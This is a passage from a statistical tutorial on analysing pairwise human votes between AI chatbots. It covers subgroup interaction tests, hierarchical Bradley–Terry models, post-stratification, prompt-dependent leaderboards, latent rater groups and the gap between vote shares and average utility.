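The right test compares the groups with each other. Their win rates differ by 11.8 points. Each win rate has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 4.3$ points. The difference is therefore about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the two age groups had the same preferences, a difference at least this large would appear in about 6 of every 1,000 such studies (a p-value of 0.006). The separate tests did not detect this difference because each used only half the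 votes.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that two groups differ because the margin is significant in one but not in the other. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* describes this as a frequent error in cancer trials. Suppose that 544 raters in each age group cast one vote each, and A wins 305 votes from the young (56.1%) and 287 from the old (52.8%). The p-value is about 0.005 for the young raters' margin and about 0.2 for the older raters' margin. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and dismiss the second. Yet the difference between the groups is only 3.3 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points, so these votes are quite compatible with identical preferences. Gelman works through the same pair of p-values in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019).

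A logistic regression tests the same difference and lets the evaluator take other factors into account. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that A wins. An even split has log-odds of 0, a 56% win rate has log-odds of about +0.24, and a 44% win rate has log-odds of about −0.24. The simplest regression for the example is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \alpha + \gamma x,$$

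where $x$ is +1 for a younger rater and −1 for an older one. The votes in the table give $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.24$, with a standard error of 0.09 for $\gamma$. The estimate of $\gamma$ is again more than 2.7 standard errors from zero. If raters cast several votes each, the evaluator should use clustered standard errors here too.

The regression is useful because we can add terms to it. In the earlier example, where all raters preferred A for coding and B for writing but young raters brought more coding prompts, a regression on age alone would also give $\gamma = 0.24$. With a second term for the task, the age coefficient would fall to zero and the task coefficient would be 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% win rate. A term for the side of the screen on which A appeared can similarly account for raters' habit of favoring one side.

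Adding a product of the age and task terms to the model tests whether the gap between age groups is larger for coding than for writing. The answer can depend on the scale. If A's win rates among young and old raters are 60% and 50% for writing, and 90% and 80% for coding, the gap is 10 percentage points for both tasks, but in log-odds it is twice as large for coding. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* discusses this difficulty in clinical trials, where researchers can measure a treatment's effect in several ways. The choice of scale doesn't affect the direction of a preference, because a win rate above 50% always has positive log-odds.

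### Testing whether groups prefer different systems

A significant interaction does not establish that two groups have opposed preferences, since both may prefer the same system to different degrees. In 1985 the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for effects in opposite directions, designed for trials in which a treatment might help some patients and harm others. The null hypothesis of an ordinary interaction test is that the two groups' margins are equal. The Gail–Simon test uses a broader null hypothesis, that neither group prefers B or neither group prefers A, and rejects it only if the votes provide enough evidence against both possibilities.

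Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, give the calculation for two groups. If the estimated margins have the same sign, the test statistic $T$ is zero. If they have opposite signs, the evaluator divides each margin $\hat{d}_g$ by its standard error and squares the result. The smaller of the two squares is the statistic:

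$$T = \min\left\{\left(\frac{\hat{d}_1}{\text{SE}_1}\right)^2, \left(\frac{\hat{d}_2}{\text{SE}_2}\right)^2\right\}, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\chi^2_1 > T).$$

Here $\chi^2_1$ is the square of a standard normal variable. In the table above, both margins are about 1.95 standard errors from zero, so $T$ is 3.8 and the p-value is about 0.025. This is evidence that the two groups' preferences differ and that they go in opposite directions.

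The Gail–Simon test is demanding because its result depends on the group with the weaker evidence. Suppose instead that younger raters had chosen A 62% of the time and older raters 49% of the time. The gap would grow to 13 points, and the ordinary interaction test would give a p-value of 0.002. But the older raters' margin would be only a third of a standard error below zero, and the Gail–Simon p-value would be 0.37. There would be clear evidence that the age groups differed, but no real evidence that older raters preferred B.

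To show at the 5% level that two groups have opposite preferences, their margins must lie on opposite sides of zero, each at least 1.645 standard errors away. The planning section used a threshold of 1.96. The lower threshold is enough because a false positive is most likely when one group has a strong preference and the other has none, and it then occurs only if chance moves the indifferent group's estimate far enough in one particular direction. With 544 votes from each group and true margins of 6 points in opposite directions, using 1.645 instead of 1.96 raises the chance of detecting the opposite preferences from 64% to about 77%.

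With more than two groups, the evaluator sums the squares separately for groups that lean towards A and groups that lean towards B, then takes the smaller sum. The value needed for significance rises from 2.71 with two groups to 4.23 with three. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the test as not very powerful, and newer methods can detect changes of direction that it misses. On a dataset that Gail and Simon analysed, their test gives a p-value of 0.088, while a newer test reported in *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) gives 0.040. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) found that a conditional method improved power in simulations with 100 groups. In a test for groups that prefer B, this method excludes groups that lean clearly towards A, because they would dilute the evidence.

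Held's R function *gailSimon* does the calculation using only the estimates and their standard errors. The version in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* requires two treatment arms in every group, so it is less convenient for pairwise votes.

An evaluator may also want to claim that young raters prefer A while older raters have no preference. Hudson and Shojaie show that no ordinary test can establish this, because an estimate can never prove that a margin is exactly zero. They propose testing whether one effect is at least a chosen multiple of the other. For pairwise votes, an equivalence test may be easier to explain. If 5,000 older raters choose A 50.2% of the time, the 90% interval runs from 49.0% to 51.4%, so the evaluator can say that older raters choose A at a rate within 2 points of 50%.

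### Many systems and small groups

When a study compares many systems, each group casts few votes on each pair. Petrova and colleagues compared 28 systems, which form 378 pairs, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each demographic group, an average of only five to seven per pair. Raw win rates would also be misleading, because an algorithm selected the most informative pairs separately for each group, so a system could face stronger opponents in one group than in another.

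Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all the votes, a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. Each system has a baseline score $\theta$, plus an adjustment $u$ for every age group, ethnic group and political group. The adjustment is positive if the group likes the system more than raters in general do. For a given rater, A's advantage over B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left[(u_A^{\text{age}} + u_A^{\text{eth}} + u_A^{\text{pol}}) - (u_B^{\text{age}} + u_B^{\text{eth}} + u_B^{\text{pol}})\right],$$

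and the chances of the three outcomes are

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \quad P(\text{B wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The parameter $\nu$ controls how often raters call a tie. For two evenly matched systems, a value of 0.22 produces 10% ties and 3.7 produces 65%.

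To reproduce the 56/44 example, suppose that A and B have the same baseline, and that the young raters' adjustment is 0.21 higher for A than for B. Then $\eta$ is 0.12. With $\nu = 0.22$, young raters choose A 50.5% of the time, choose B 39.6% of the time and call a tie the rest of the time, so A gets 56% of the decisive votes. In this model, the log-odds that a decisive vote goes to A are $2\eta$, so a score difference has twice the effect on the log-odds that it has in the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier.

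Fitting all the adjustments at once helps separate the effects of characteristics that tend to occur together. If young raters in the sample are more likely to be Democrats, a table by party will show part of the age difference as a party difference. The model can attribute that part to age by comparing younger and older raters within each party. When a rater's group is unknown, the model sets that adjustment to zero, which treats the rater as average in that respect.

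The model's tie parameter varies with the question raters answer, but not with the rater. Older participants declared more ties, and because the model does not account for differences in how reluctant raters are to choose, it may underestimate how strongly older participants prefer one system to another.

### How partial pooling changes small groups' results

Petrova and colleagues use partial pooling to estimate the adjustments. The adjustments for each characteristic share a typical size, $\tau$, which the model estimates from the votes. If the age groups' votes differ little beyond what chance would produce, $\tau$ is small and the model pulls every age adjustment towards zero. If they differ a lot, $\tau$ is larger and the adjustments stay closer to the raw data.

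A simpler case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the overall win rate is 50%, that groups' true win rates typically vary around it by $t$ points, and that one group's observed rate has a standard error of $s$ points. Partial pooling keeps a fraction $t^2/(t^2 + s^2)$ of the group's observed distance from 50%. Take a group that chose A 60% of the time:

| Votes from the group | Standard error | Estimate if groups vary by 5 points | Estimate if groups vary by 1 point |
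|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 59.6% | 55.0% |

Pooling keeps the evaluator from reading too much into chance patterns in a small group's votes, but it also makes a small group with a truly unusual preference look more ordinary than it is. The same applies to an unusual system, since all 28 systems share one $\tau$ for age. If most of them appeal equally to young and old raters, the model will understate the age gap for one that does not.

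In a Bayesian model like this one, the analyst also states beforehand which values of $\tau$ are plausible. Petrova and colleagues chose a distribution with an average of about 0.08. At that value, two age groups would typically differ by about 5 points on an evenly matched pair, so a 12-point gap would be unusual but quite possible. A large study can contain enough data to outweigh this assumption, but in a small one the analyst should check whether a different distribution changes the results.

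### Post-stratification

A recruited sample rarely matches the population of interest. Post-stratification weights each group's result by its share of the population instead of its share of the votes. In the original example, the 10,000 votes split evenly. If only 30% of the intended users are under 35, reweighting those votes gives the 47.6% win rate found earlier for that mix of ages, with an interval from about 46.6% to 48.6%.

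Petrova and colleagues reweight scores instead of win rates. They add to each system's baseline the average of its adjustments, weighted by census shares, and calculate win rates from the result:

$$\theta_A^{\text{pop}} = \theta_A + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_g w_g^{\text{age}} u_{A,g}^{\text{age}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{eth}} u_{A,g}^{\text{eth}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{pol}} u_{A,g}^{\text{pol}}\right).$$

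For margins of a few points, averaging log-odds gives almost the same answer as averaging win rates. When groups have strong, opposed preferences, the two methods can disagree about the winner. If 40% of people choose A 95% of the time and the other 60% choose it 18% of the time, A wins 48.8% of all votes. Averaging the groups' log-odds gives A a win rate of 56.7%, because the near-unanimous group's log-odds are very large. An evaluator who wants to know how the population would vote should calculate each group's win rate first and then average the win rates.

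Reweighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If older people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with technology, giving them more weight will not make the result representative of other older people.

### What separate adjustments for age and party miss

The adjustments in this model add up. Being older shifts a rater's preference by the same amount whatever the rater's politics, so the model has no place for a preference found only among older members of one party. Suppose that four groups of equal size vote on A and B, and only the older supporters of party X have any preference:

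| Raters | True win rate for A | Estimate from an additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Older, party X | 74% | 68% |
| Older, other parties | 50% | 56% |
| Younger, party X | 50% | 56% |
| Younger, other parties | 50% | 44% |

The additive model understates the one real preference and attributes part of it to two groups that have no preference. It also estimates that young supporters of other parties prefer B, although nobody does. More votes would not correct these errors, because the model would produce the same estimates with unlimited data.

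An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing the model's predictions with the raw votes in each combination of groups. If they differ, the evaluator can add an adjustment for each combination, using partial pooling to stabilize the estimates for small ones. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. The age and party groups that Petrova and colleagues used make nine combinations in the United States and fifteen in the United Kingdom, before any division by ethnicity. Post-stratification then requires the population count for each combination, such as older supporters of party X, which separate totals for age and party do not provide.

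### Splitting votes by prompt

Evaluators can apply the same interaction tests to kinds of prompt. On open sites, they can often split the data only this way. The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used, for example, included the language and the type of task.

Language is a characteristic of both prompts and raters, so differences between languages can be hard to interpret. If A wins on English prompts and B wins on French ones, French speakers may have different tastes, or B may write better French. Bilingual raters who judge both languages could help separate these explanations. The distinction may not matter to a company that only needs to choose a system for its French site.

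Narrow categories get too few votes for separate leaderboards. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of prompts on Chatbot Arena. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. To get that many SQL votes, the site would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total, which they round up to about a million.

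They instead predict the ranking from the text of the prompt. They replace the part of a small language model that produces words with a layer that produces one Bradley–Terry score for each system. The usual formula then turns these prompt-dependent scores into the chance that A beats B. The model is trained on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to make these probabilities fit the data. A model that gave the same scores for every prompt would reproduce the ordinary leaderboard. Votes on one prompt also affect the scores for similar prompts, so the method works somewhat like partial pooling without fixed categories.

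One version also uses "both are bad" votes. It includes an imaginary bad system with a fixed score, and a "both are bad" vote becomes more likely as the two real systems' scores fall. An evaluator can then tell whether an even split is between two good answers or two poor ones.

Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 comparisons held out from training. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and taking the prompt into account added an improvement several times as large. This is good evidence that preferences between systems vary a great deal with the prompt, although a prompt's language and wording also carry some information about the person who wrote it.

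They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the system with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 the best version scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, against 1364 for the best single system available to it. That 25-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 54%. The lead grew to 51 points, or about 57%, when each was scored on its own weakest category, so choosing by prompt helped most where a single system was weak. The predicted winner can also change with the task. OpenAI's o1-mini is predicted to beat an older version of GPT-4o on arithmetic but lose to it on writing a suspenseful horror story.

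To rank systems for a company's own mix of prompts, Frick and colleagues average the predicted win rates and fit a single set of scores to the averages. For Chinese and for mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. The company doesn't need to collect votes on its prompts, but this approach assumes that the training data contains similar prompts and that Arena voters share its customers' tastes.

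The method predicts the average vote on a prompt, so it can't distinguish between people who disagree about the same prompt. If young and old users both ask for a bedtime story but prefer different systems, the predicted split may be close to even. Applying the method to one person's past prompts produces a ranking suited to what that person asks for, but this assumes that the person judges answers as other voters do.

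### When preferences between systems form a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model places all systems on a single scale, even when fitted separately for each prompt. A single scale may not represent the combined votes of groups with different preferences. Suppose that a third of raters rank three systems A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. If every pair has the same number of votes, the model gives the three systems equal scores, so they tie on the leaderboard, and it predicts an even split for every pair instead of the actual 67% to 33%.

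*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with a mix of systems, in proportions chosen so that no system would win more than half of its decisive comparisons against a system drawn at random from the mix. In the example, each system makes up one third of the mix. If one system beats every other, it makes up the whole mix. Game theorists call such a mix an equilibrium. The paper estimates one for each context, which can be a prompt, a task, a language or a group of users.

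The method first predicts the margin between every two systems in a given context. Each vote covers only one pair, so the method corrects these predictions using their errors on the observed votes, giving more weight to pairs that the platform rarely showed. It then trains a second model to predict the mix directly from the context. In simulations with three or five voters who had different rankings, this came closer to the true equilibrium than Bradley–Terry methods did. With a single voter, whose preferences could not form a cycle, it had no clear advantage.

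The improvement was small in a more realistic test with ten language models and 8,742 prompts, where three automated judges supplied the preferences. Ma and colleagues measured the margin, in wins minus losses, by which the best possible opponent would beat each method's choice. The margin averaged 38.0 points for their method, 39.5 for the best Bradley–Terry version and 42.3 for a single mix used on all prompts. It would be zero at equilibrium, so even the best method was still far from equilibrium on individual prompts.

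They also analysed 17,480 human votes from Arena on 15 systems, and computed a mix for each subgroup of prompts. The distance between two mixes is the share of one that would have to move between systems to match the other. This distance was 0.90 between prompts with and without code, 0.50 between prompts with and without mathematics, and zero between prompts that did and did not test instruction following. The average distance across five language groups was 0.61.

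These distances are a poor measure of how much subgroups disagree. If system A beats system B 51% of the time in one subgroup and 49% in another, A gets the whole share in the first and B gets it in the second, so a 2-point difference produces the maximum distance of 1. Subgroups can also be very small. In a related comparison, Ma and colleagues included some with as few as 100 votes, or about one for each of the 105 pairs of systems. For English prompts that tested instruction following but involved no code or mathematics, their method divided most of the share between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a direct calculation from the votes gave 58% to GPT-4.1. They treat the Arena results as descriptive because the true equilibria are unknown. An evaluator who wants to show that coding changes people's preferences would do better to test the interaction for a few important pairs.

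### Adjusting for length and formatting

Leaderboards also adjust for the style of the answers, but this does not analyse how raters' tastes differ. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that launched Chatbot Arena, added four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each term has its own coefficient, just as each system has its own score. The adjusted scores estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

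Suppose that A and B win equally often, but A writes longer answers, and the regression estimates that the extra length raises A's log-odds of winning by 0.24. A's adjusted win rate is then 44%, the same as its win rate among older raters in the earlier example. Those older raters actually voted for B more often, whereas the adjusted figure estimates how often A would win if both systems' answers were equally long. In this case, every group of raters may still be split evenly over the actual answers. A developer who can shorten A's answers might want the adjusted figure, but a company choosing between the systems as they are needs the unadjusted one.

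The adjustment also depends on separating style from quality, which may not be possible from votes alone. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, in which case removing the effect of length also removes part of what raters valued. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adjusts for emotional tone, similarly acknowledges that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

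Estimating a separate effect of length for each age group, as suggested earlier, can also help explain a gap between the groups. If the gap disappears once the regression includes these effects, the groups probably disagree only about the length of the two systems' answers, and a setting for shorter or longer answers might satisfy both.

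## Looking for groups that were not specified in advance

The tests in the previous section compare groups that the evaluator named before collecting votes, but preferences may also differ between other groups. If the evaluator recorded education and occupation as well as age, they may find these groups by searching the records. If no recorded characteristic identifies the groups, they are latent, and the evaluator needs several votes from each rater to detect them.

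### Searching the recorded characteristics

A Bradley–Terry tree automates the search. It first fits one set of scores to all the votes and tests whether the scores vary with each recorded characteristic. It then splits the raters by the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation and repeats the procedure within each group until no characteristic reaches significance. For a numerical characteristic such as age, it picks the cut-off that fits the votes best. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis published the method in 2011. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) cites their paper and the package psychotree, which fits such trees.

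*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses trees to group datasets by which recommendation algorithms do best on them. One tree had to split first on whether a dataset was sequential, which was already known to matter, while a second tree had no required first split. An analyst could likewise split raters first by a characteristic chosen in advance, such as age, and then use the tree algorithm to find further divisions within each age group.

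Trees can find preferences held only by people with a particular combination of characteristics. In the earlier example, only older supporters of party X preferred A, and a model with separate adjustments for age and party got all four groups wrong. A tree could get all four right by splitting first on age (62% against 50%) and then on party among older raters (74% against 50%). But a tree can miss a pattern in which neither characteristic matters alone. Suppose the four groups are the same size, and young supporters of X and older supporters of other parties choose A 60% of the time, while the other two groups choose it 40% of the time. Young and older raters then each choose A 50% of the time overall, as do supporters of X and supporters of other parties, so neither characteristic gives the algorithm a useful first split.

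A forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a random selection of raters and characteristics, and averages their predictions. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single split, but the forest gives a prediction for each rater instead of a short list of groups.

Both methods will find differences that arose by chance. If the 544-vote study had recorded 20 unrelated characteristics, each dividing the raters in half, and none affected preferences, the largest of the 20 differences would still typically be about 9 points. The evaluator should therefore set aside a random half of the raters before searching, and use the ordinary interaction test on that half to check whatever the search finds. With a forest, the evaluator can check whether the reserved raters predicted to like A most choose it more often than those predicted to like it least. The split has to be by rater, because if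 someone had votes in both halves, their personal taste would affect both the search and the check.

Confirming a difference requires a larger study. The reserved half alone must contain 544 votes for an 80% chance of confirming a 12-point difference between groups of equal size, and more if the search produces several candidate groups to test.

### Why one vote per rater cannot reveal latent groups

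Suppose that every rater compares the same two outputs, A and B, once and must choose one. A wins half the votes if everyone flips a coin, but also if half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B. Without other information about the raters, no number of votes is enough to tell these two cases apart.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such votes determine the overall margin, but not how much raters differ from one another or how many would have called a tie if the form had allowed it. No statistical test can recover this information from the votes.

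A second vote from each rater does help. A rater who chooses A with probability $p$ gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is lowest when $p$ is one half:

| Population | A's win rate | Raters who repeat their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose A 56% of the time, half 44% | 50% | 50.7% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 68% |
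| 18% always choose A, 18% always choose B, the rest flip a coin | 50% | 68% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 100% |

The right benchmark for how often one rater's two votes agree is how often two different raters agree, which is 50% only if the overall vote is even. If every rater chose A 70% of the time, two votes would agree 58% of the time, whether they came from one rater or two. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates of agreement equals twice the variance of $p$ across raters, so it is zero only if all raters have the same $p$.

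Two votes per rater measure how widely preferences vary but don't reveal the number of groups or their sizes, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. Three votes per rater don't separate the two populations in those rows either, since 52% of raters in both would vote the same way all three times. With four votes per rater, the share voting the same way every time would be 41% in one population and 44% in the other.

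### How many raters it takes

If two equal camps choose A at rates $d$ above and below one half, repeat agreement exceeds 50% by $2d^2$. Putting this excess into the formula from the planning section gives the number of raters needed for 80% power, with two votes each:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96}{(2d^2)^2} = \frac{0.49}{d^4}.$$

About 60 raters are enough for camps at 80% and 20%, but for camps at 56% and 44% the excess is only 0.7 points, so the study would need about 38,000 raters. If the evaluator had recorded a characteristic that distinguished these two camps, 544 votes would have been enough.

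Even an imperfect marker is much better than none. If 80% of the camp that prefers A is young and 80% of the other camp is older, the two age groups' win rates differ by 7.2 points instead of the 12 that separate the camps. Detecting that difference takes about 1,500 raters with one vote each. Asking raters a few more background questions is therefore worthwhile before paying for thousands of repeated votes.

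More votes per rater also help, because each pair of votes by the same person gives another check on agreement. Twenty votes make 190 pairs. By a rough calculation, about 230 raters with 20 votes each could detect camps at 56% and 44%, which reduces the total from 76,000 votes to 4,600. This assumes each camp leans the same way by the same amount on all 20 prompts.

Evaluators who already have several votes per rater can look for this agreement without a new study. The correlation $r$ between two votes by the same rater, which the planning section treated as a problem because it increases the number of votes required, is also evidence that raters differ. When the overall vote is even, an $r$ of 0.1 means that two votes by the same rater match 55% of the time. Two equally sized groups that prefer one system in 66% and 34% of their votes would produce this correlation, but so would many other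 distributions of preferences.

### Repeating the prompt or changing it

These calculations assume that a rater's votes are independent once we know their preference. That is doubtful when the rater sees the same two outputs again, because someone who chose at random may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would look like a firm preference. Leaving time between the two votes, mixing in other comparisons and randomising the sides each time reduce this problem. Randomising the sides also prevents a rater who always clicks on the left from appearing consistent.

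Using new prompts avoids the problem of memory, but it measures something different. Suppose each rater has a firm opinion on every pair of outputs, but favours A on half the prompts and B on the other half, in no regular pattern. Agreement would be 100% when the prompt is repeated and 50% when it changes. The first figure shows that people's choices are deliberate, and the second shows that nobody has a general preference for either system. A company that wants to assign one system to each user needs to know users' general preferences, so it should use new prompts.

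With new prompts, the evaluator must also separate the rater's taste from the effect of the task. If everyone prefers A for coding, a programmer who brings two coding prompts will probably choose A twice. When raters share a list of prompts, the evaluator can check whether votes on two prompts agree more often when they come from the same person than when they come from different people.

Repeated votes still cannot distinguish a rater who sees no difference between two outputs from one who wavers between them, since both split their forced choices about evenly. Offering a tie option can separate the two. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting single votes from most raters and repeated votes from a smaller set, and allowing some raters to abstain. In their simulations, only this combination reliably separated random disagreement, stable disagreement and hidden ties. But the stable disagreement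 they simulated was strong, equivalent to camps at about 80% and 20%. Their smallest samples would have little chance of detecting camps at 56% and 44%.

### Mixture models

A mixture model assumes that raters belong to a fixed number of latent groups and estimates each group's size and preferences from the votes. The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess and improves it in two alternating steps. Suppose that rater $i$ has cast $a_i$ votes for A and $b_i$ for B, and that the current guess gives group $k$ a share $\eta_k$ of the raters and a win rate of $p_k$ for A. The expectation step calculates the probability that the rater belongs to each group:

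$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k\,p_k^{a_i}(1-p_k)^{b_i}}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\,p_\ell^{a_i}(1-p_\ell)^{b_i}}.$$

The maximisation step recalculates each group's share and win rate, counting each rater in group $k$ with weight $\gamma_{ik}$:

$$\eta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\,a_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\,(a_i+b_i)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of raters. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If two groups of equal size choose A 80% and 20% of the time, a rater who chose A in four of five votes has a 98% probability of belonging to the first group. If the groups choose A 56% and 44% of the time, the probability is only 67%.

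With one vote per rater, the same arithmetic can simply return the analyst's starting guess, which may then be mistaken for a discovery. Suppose that the votes split evenly and the starting guess is two equal groups in which A wins 80% and 20% of votes. Each rater who voted for A then has an 80% probability of belonging to the first group, and each rater who voted for B has a 20% probability. The new estimate of A's win rate in the first group is therefore still 80%. A starting guess of 60% and 40% would also come back unchanged.

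Even with several votes per rater, a mixture model with two groups will return two groups whether or not they exist. If raters who choose at random cast five votes each and the analyst sorts them by majority, one group will have chosen A 69% of the time and the other 31%, purely because of the sorting. The analyst can check for this by sorting raters on some of their votes and calculating the win rates from the rest. If the raters chose at random, both groups will choose A about 50% of the time in the remaining votes. If there are two real groups that choose A 80% and 20% of the time, the raters sorted into the group favoring A would choose it in about 77% of the remaining votes.

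### Choosing among three outputs

An evaluator who can get only one response from each person may learn more by showing three outputs instead of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) models a user's utility for an output as a weighted sum of the output's features, such as relevance and style, where each user has their own weights. If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, the votes on every pair of outputs split evenly, whether the weights are large or small. The evaluator therefore cannot infer the distribution of preferences from those votes.

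When users choose their favourite of three outputs, the share choosing each one can identify the distribution of preferences. Suppose three stories differ only in style, from very plain (−1) through moderate (0) to very ornate (+1). Half the users give ornateness a weight of 2, and the other half give it −2. Every pair of stories splits evenly, as it would if users were indifferent. But when everyone picks a favourite of the three, the moderate story gets only 12% of the choices, compared with a third among indifferent users.

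The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and others, has several conditions:

- Each user chooses among at least three outputs, following the same type of choice model as Bradley–Terry, extended to several options.
- Utility is a weighted sum of known features.
- The outputs vary in every direction along those features, including small differences around zero.
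- Which prompts and outputs users see has nothing to do with their preferences.
- Extremely large weights are rare enough that the averages of their powers determine the distribution.

The result also assumes unlimited users, so it can't be used to determine how many a real study would need. Self-written prompts are likely to break the fourth condition, since people's tastes and tasks are often related. Pairwise votes on varied outputs can still contain some evidence of groups whose preferences are not exact opposites. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairwise votes from each user can identify that person's weights, although the number of votes needed grows with the number of features.

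They tested the idea by training a separate language model for each latent type, using expectation-maximisation. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and made one choice. With pairwise choices, the best model for each of the two opposed types predicted that type's preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time. With three-way choices, both figures rose to 58%, but accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. When the true types were known during training, accuracy for the opposed pair reached 76% and 77%. Three-way choices therefore helped, but most of the information about the types was still missing.

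In a second test, simulated users from four countries answered 32 polling questions each, which gave the algorithm far more data. Its accuracy was still within 3 points of a single model's in every country and lower in two, so finding groups does not guarantee better predictions for their members.

### When an even vote hides unequal stakes

Votes count everyone equally, but some people may gain or lose much more than others from the choice of system. Average utility, the mean benefit over all users, takes this into account. The Bradley–Terry model can link the two if we apply it to each user separately. If A has utility $u_A$ for a user and B has utility $u_B$, the user chooses A with probability

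$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A-u_B)}},$$

where the slope $\beta$ determines how consistently people choose the system that is better for them.

Suppose that the slope is 10, and that switching from B to A would raise utility by 0.5 for half the users and lower it by 1 for the other half. The first half choose A 99.3% of the time, and the second half almost never do. A's win rate is therefore nearly even, at 49.7%, although switching to A would lower average utility by 0.25. The second half would lose twice as much as the first half would gain, but every vote counts equally.

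A system can win most of the votes while making people worse off on average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) construct such cases in *The Sign Estimator* with a slope of 1. If system A raises utility by 1 for 70% of users and lowers it by 4 for the other 30%, it wins 51.7% of the votes but lowers average utility by 0.5.

Aouad and colleagues also show that if individual utilities vary symmetrically around their average, the system with more than half the votes has the higher average utility. Symmetry means that for every user who likes A more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The first example above meets this condition, since the average change in utility is −0.25 and the two halves of the users lie 0.75 above and below it. A gets just under half the votes, but an evaluator would need nearly 180,000 votes for an 80% chance of detecting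 such a small margin. The second example does not meet the condition, and neither would any system that slightly helps most people and seriously harms a few. An evaluator who has only one vote per person cannot tell whether the condition holds.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a reason to aim for average utility. Votes depend only on the difference between two outputs' utilities, so adding a constant to all of one group's utilities would change no votes. Under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only ways of combining the groups' utilities that would also leave the ranking of outputs unchanged, and weighting every person equally gives the average. This argument still requires a common scale on which one person's gain can offset another's loss, which votes do not provide.

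Standard training on votes ranks outputs by Borda count, which is how often they beat the alternatives they happen to meet, rather than by average utility. The ranking can therefore change with the choice of alternatives, even with unlimited data. Average utility can't be recovered from anonymous single votes, but a second vote by the same user permits an approximate correction, because it can be used to estimate how much users differ.

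### What one comparison per user can guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a choice based on votes may lose. They divide the highest average utility that any available system offers by the average utility of the system chosen, and call the worst possible ratio the distortion. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. If each user makes only one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

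$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many systems to choose from. This is about 1.08 for a slope of 1, and about 5 for a slope of 10.

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. With a slope of 10, suppose that 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from system A and 0 from every other system, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group chooses A almost every time and the large group chooses it slightly less than half the time, so A ties with every other system. The other systems also tie with one another, so no method can pick out A except by luck, even though A's average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other system.

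If users make two or more comparisons each, a sufficiently elaborate rule might identify A from the pattern within each person's votes. The bound still applies to any rule that rarely chooses a system that loses to every other system, including most familiar rules. Maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses an equilibrium mix of the kind described earlier, achieves the bound. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking has a worse guarantee. For large slopes, the average utility of its top system can be about $1/\beta$ that of another system.

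Gölz and colleagues apply this warning to Chatbot Arena, where most visitors cast few votes. Their results describe the worst case and do not estimate how much utility Chatbot Arena's rankings lose. Estimating the loss would require knowing the slope and how stakes vary among users.

### How many repeats reveal average utility

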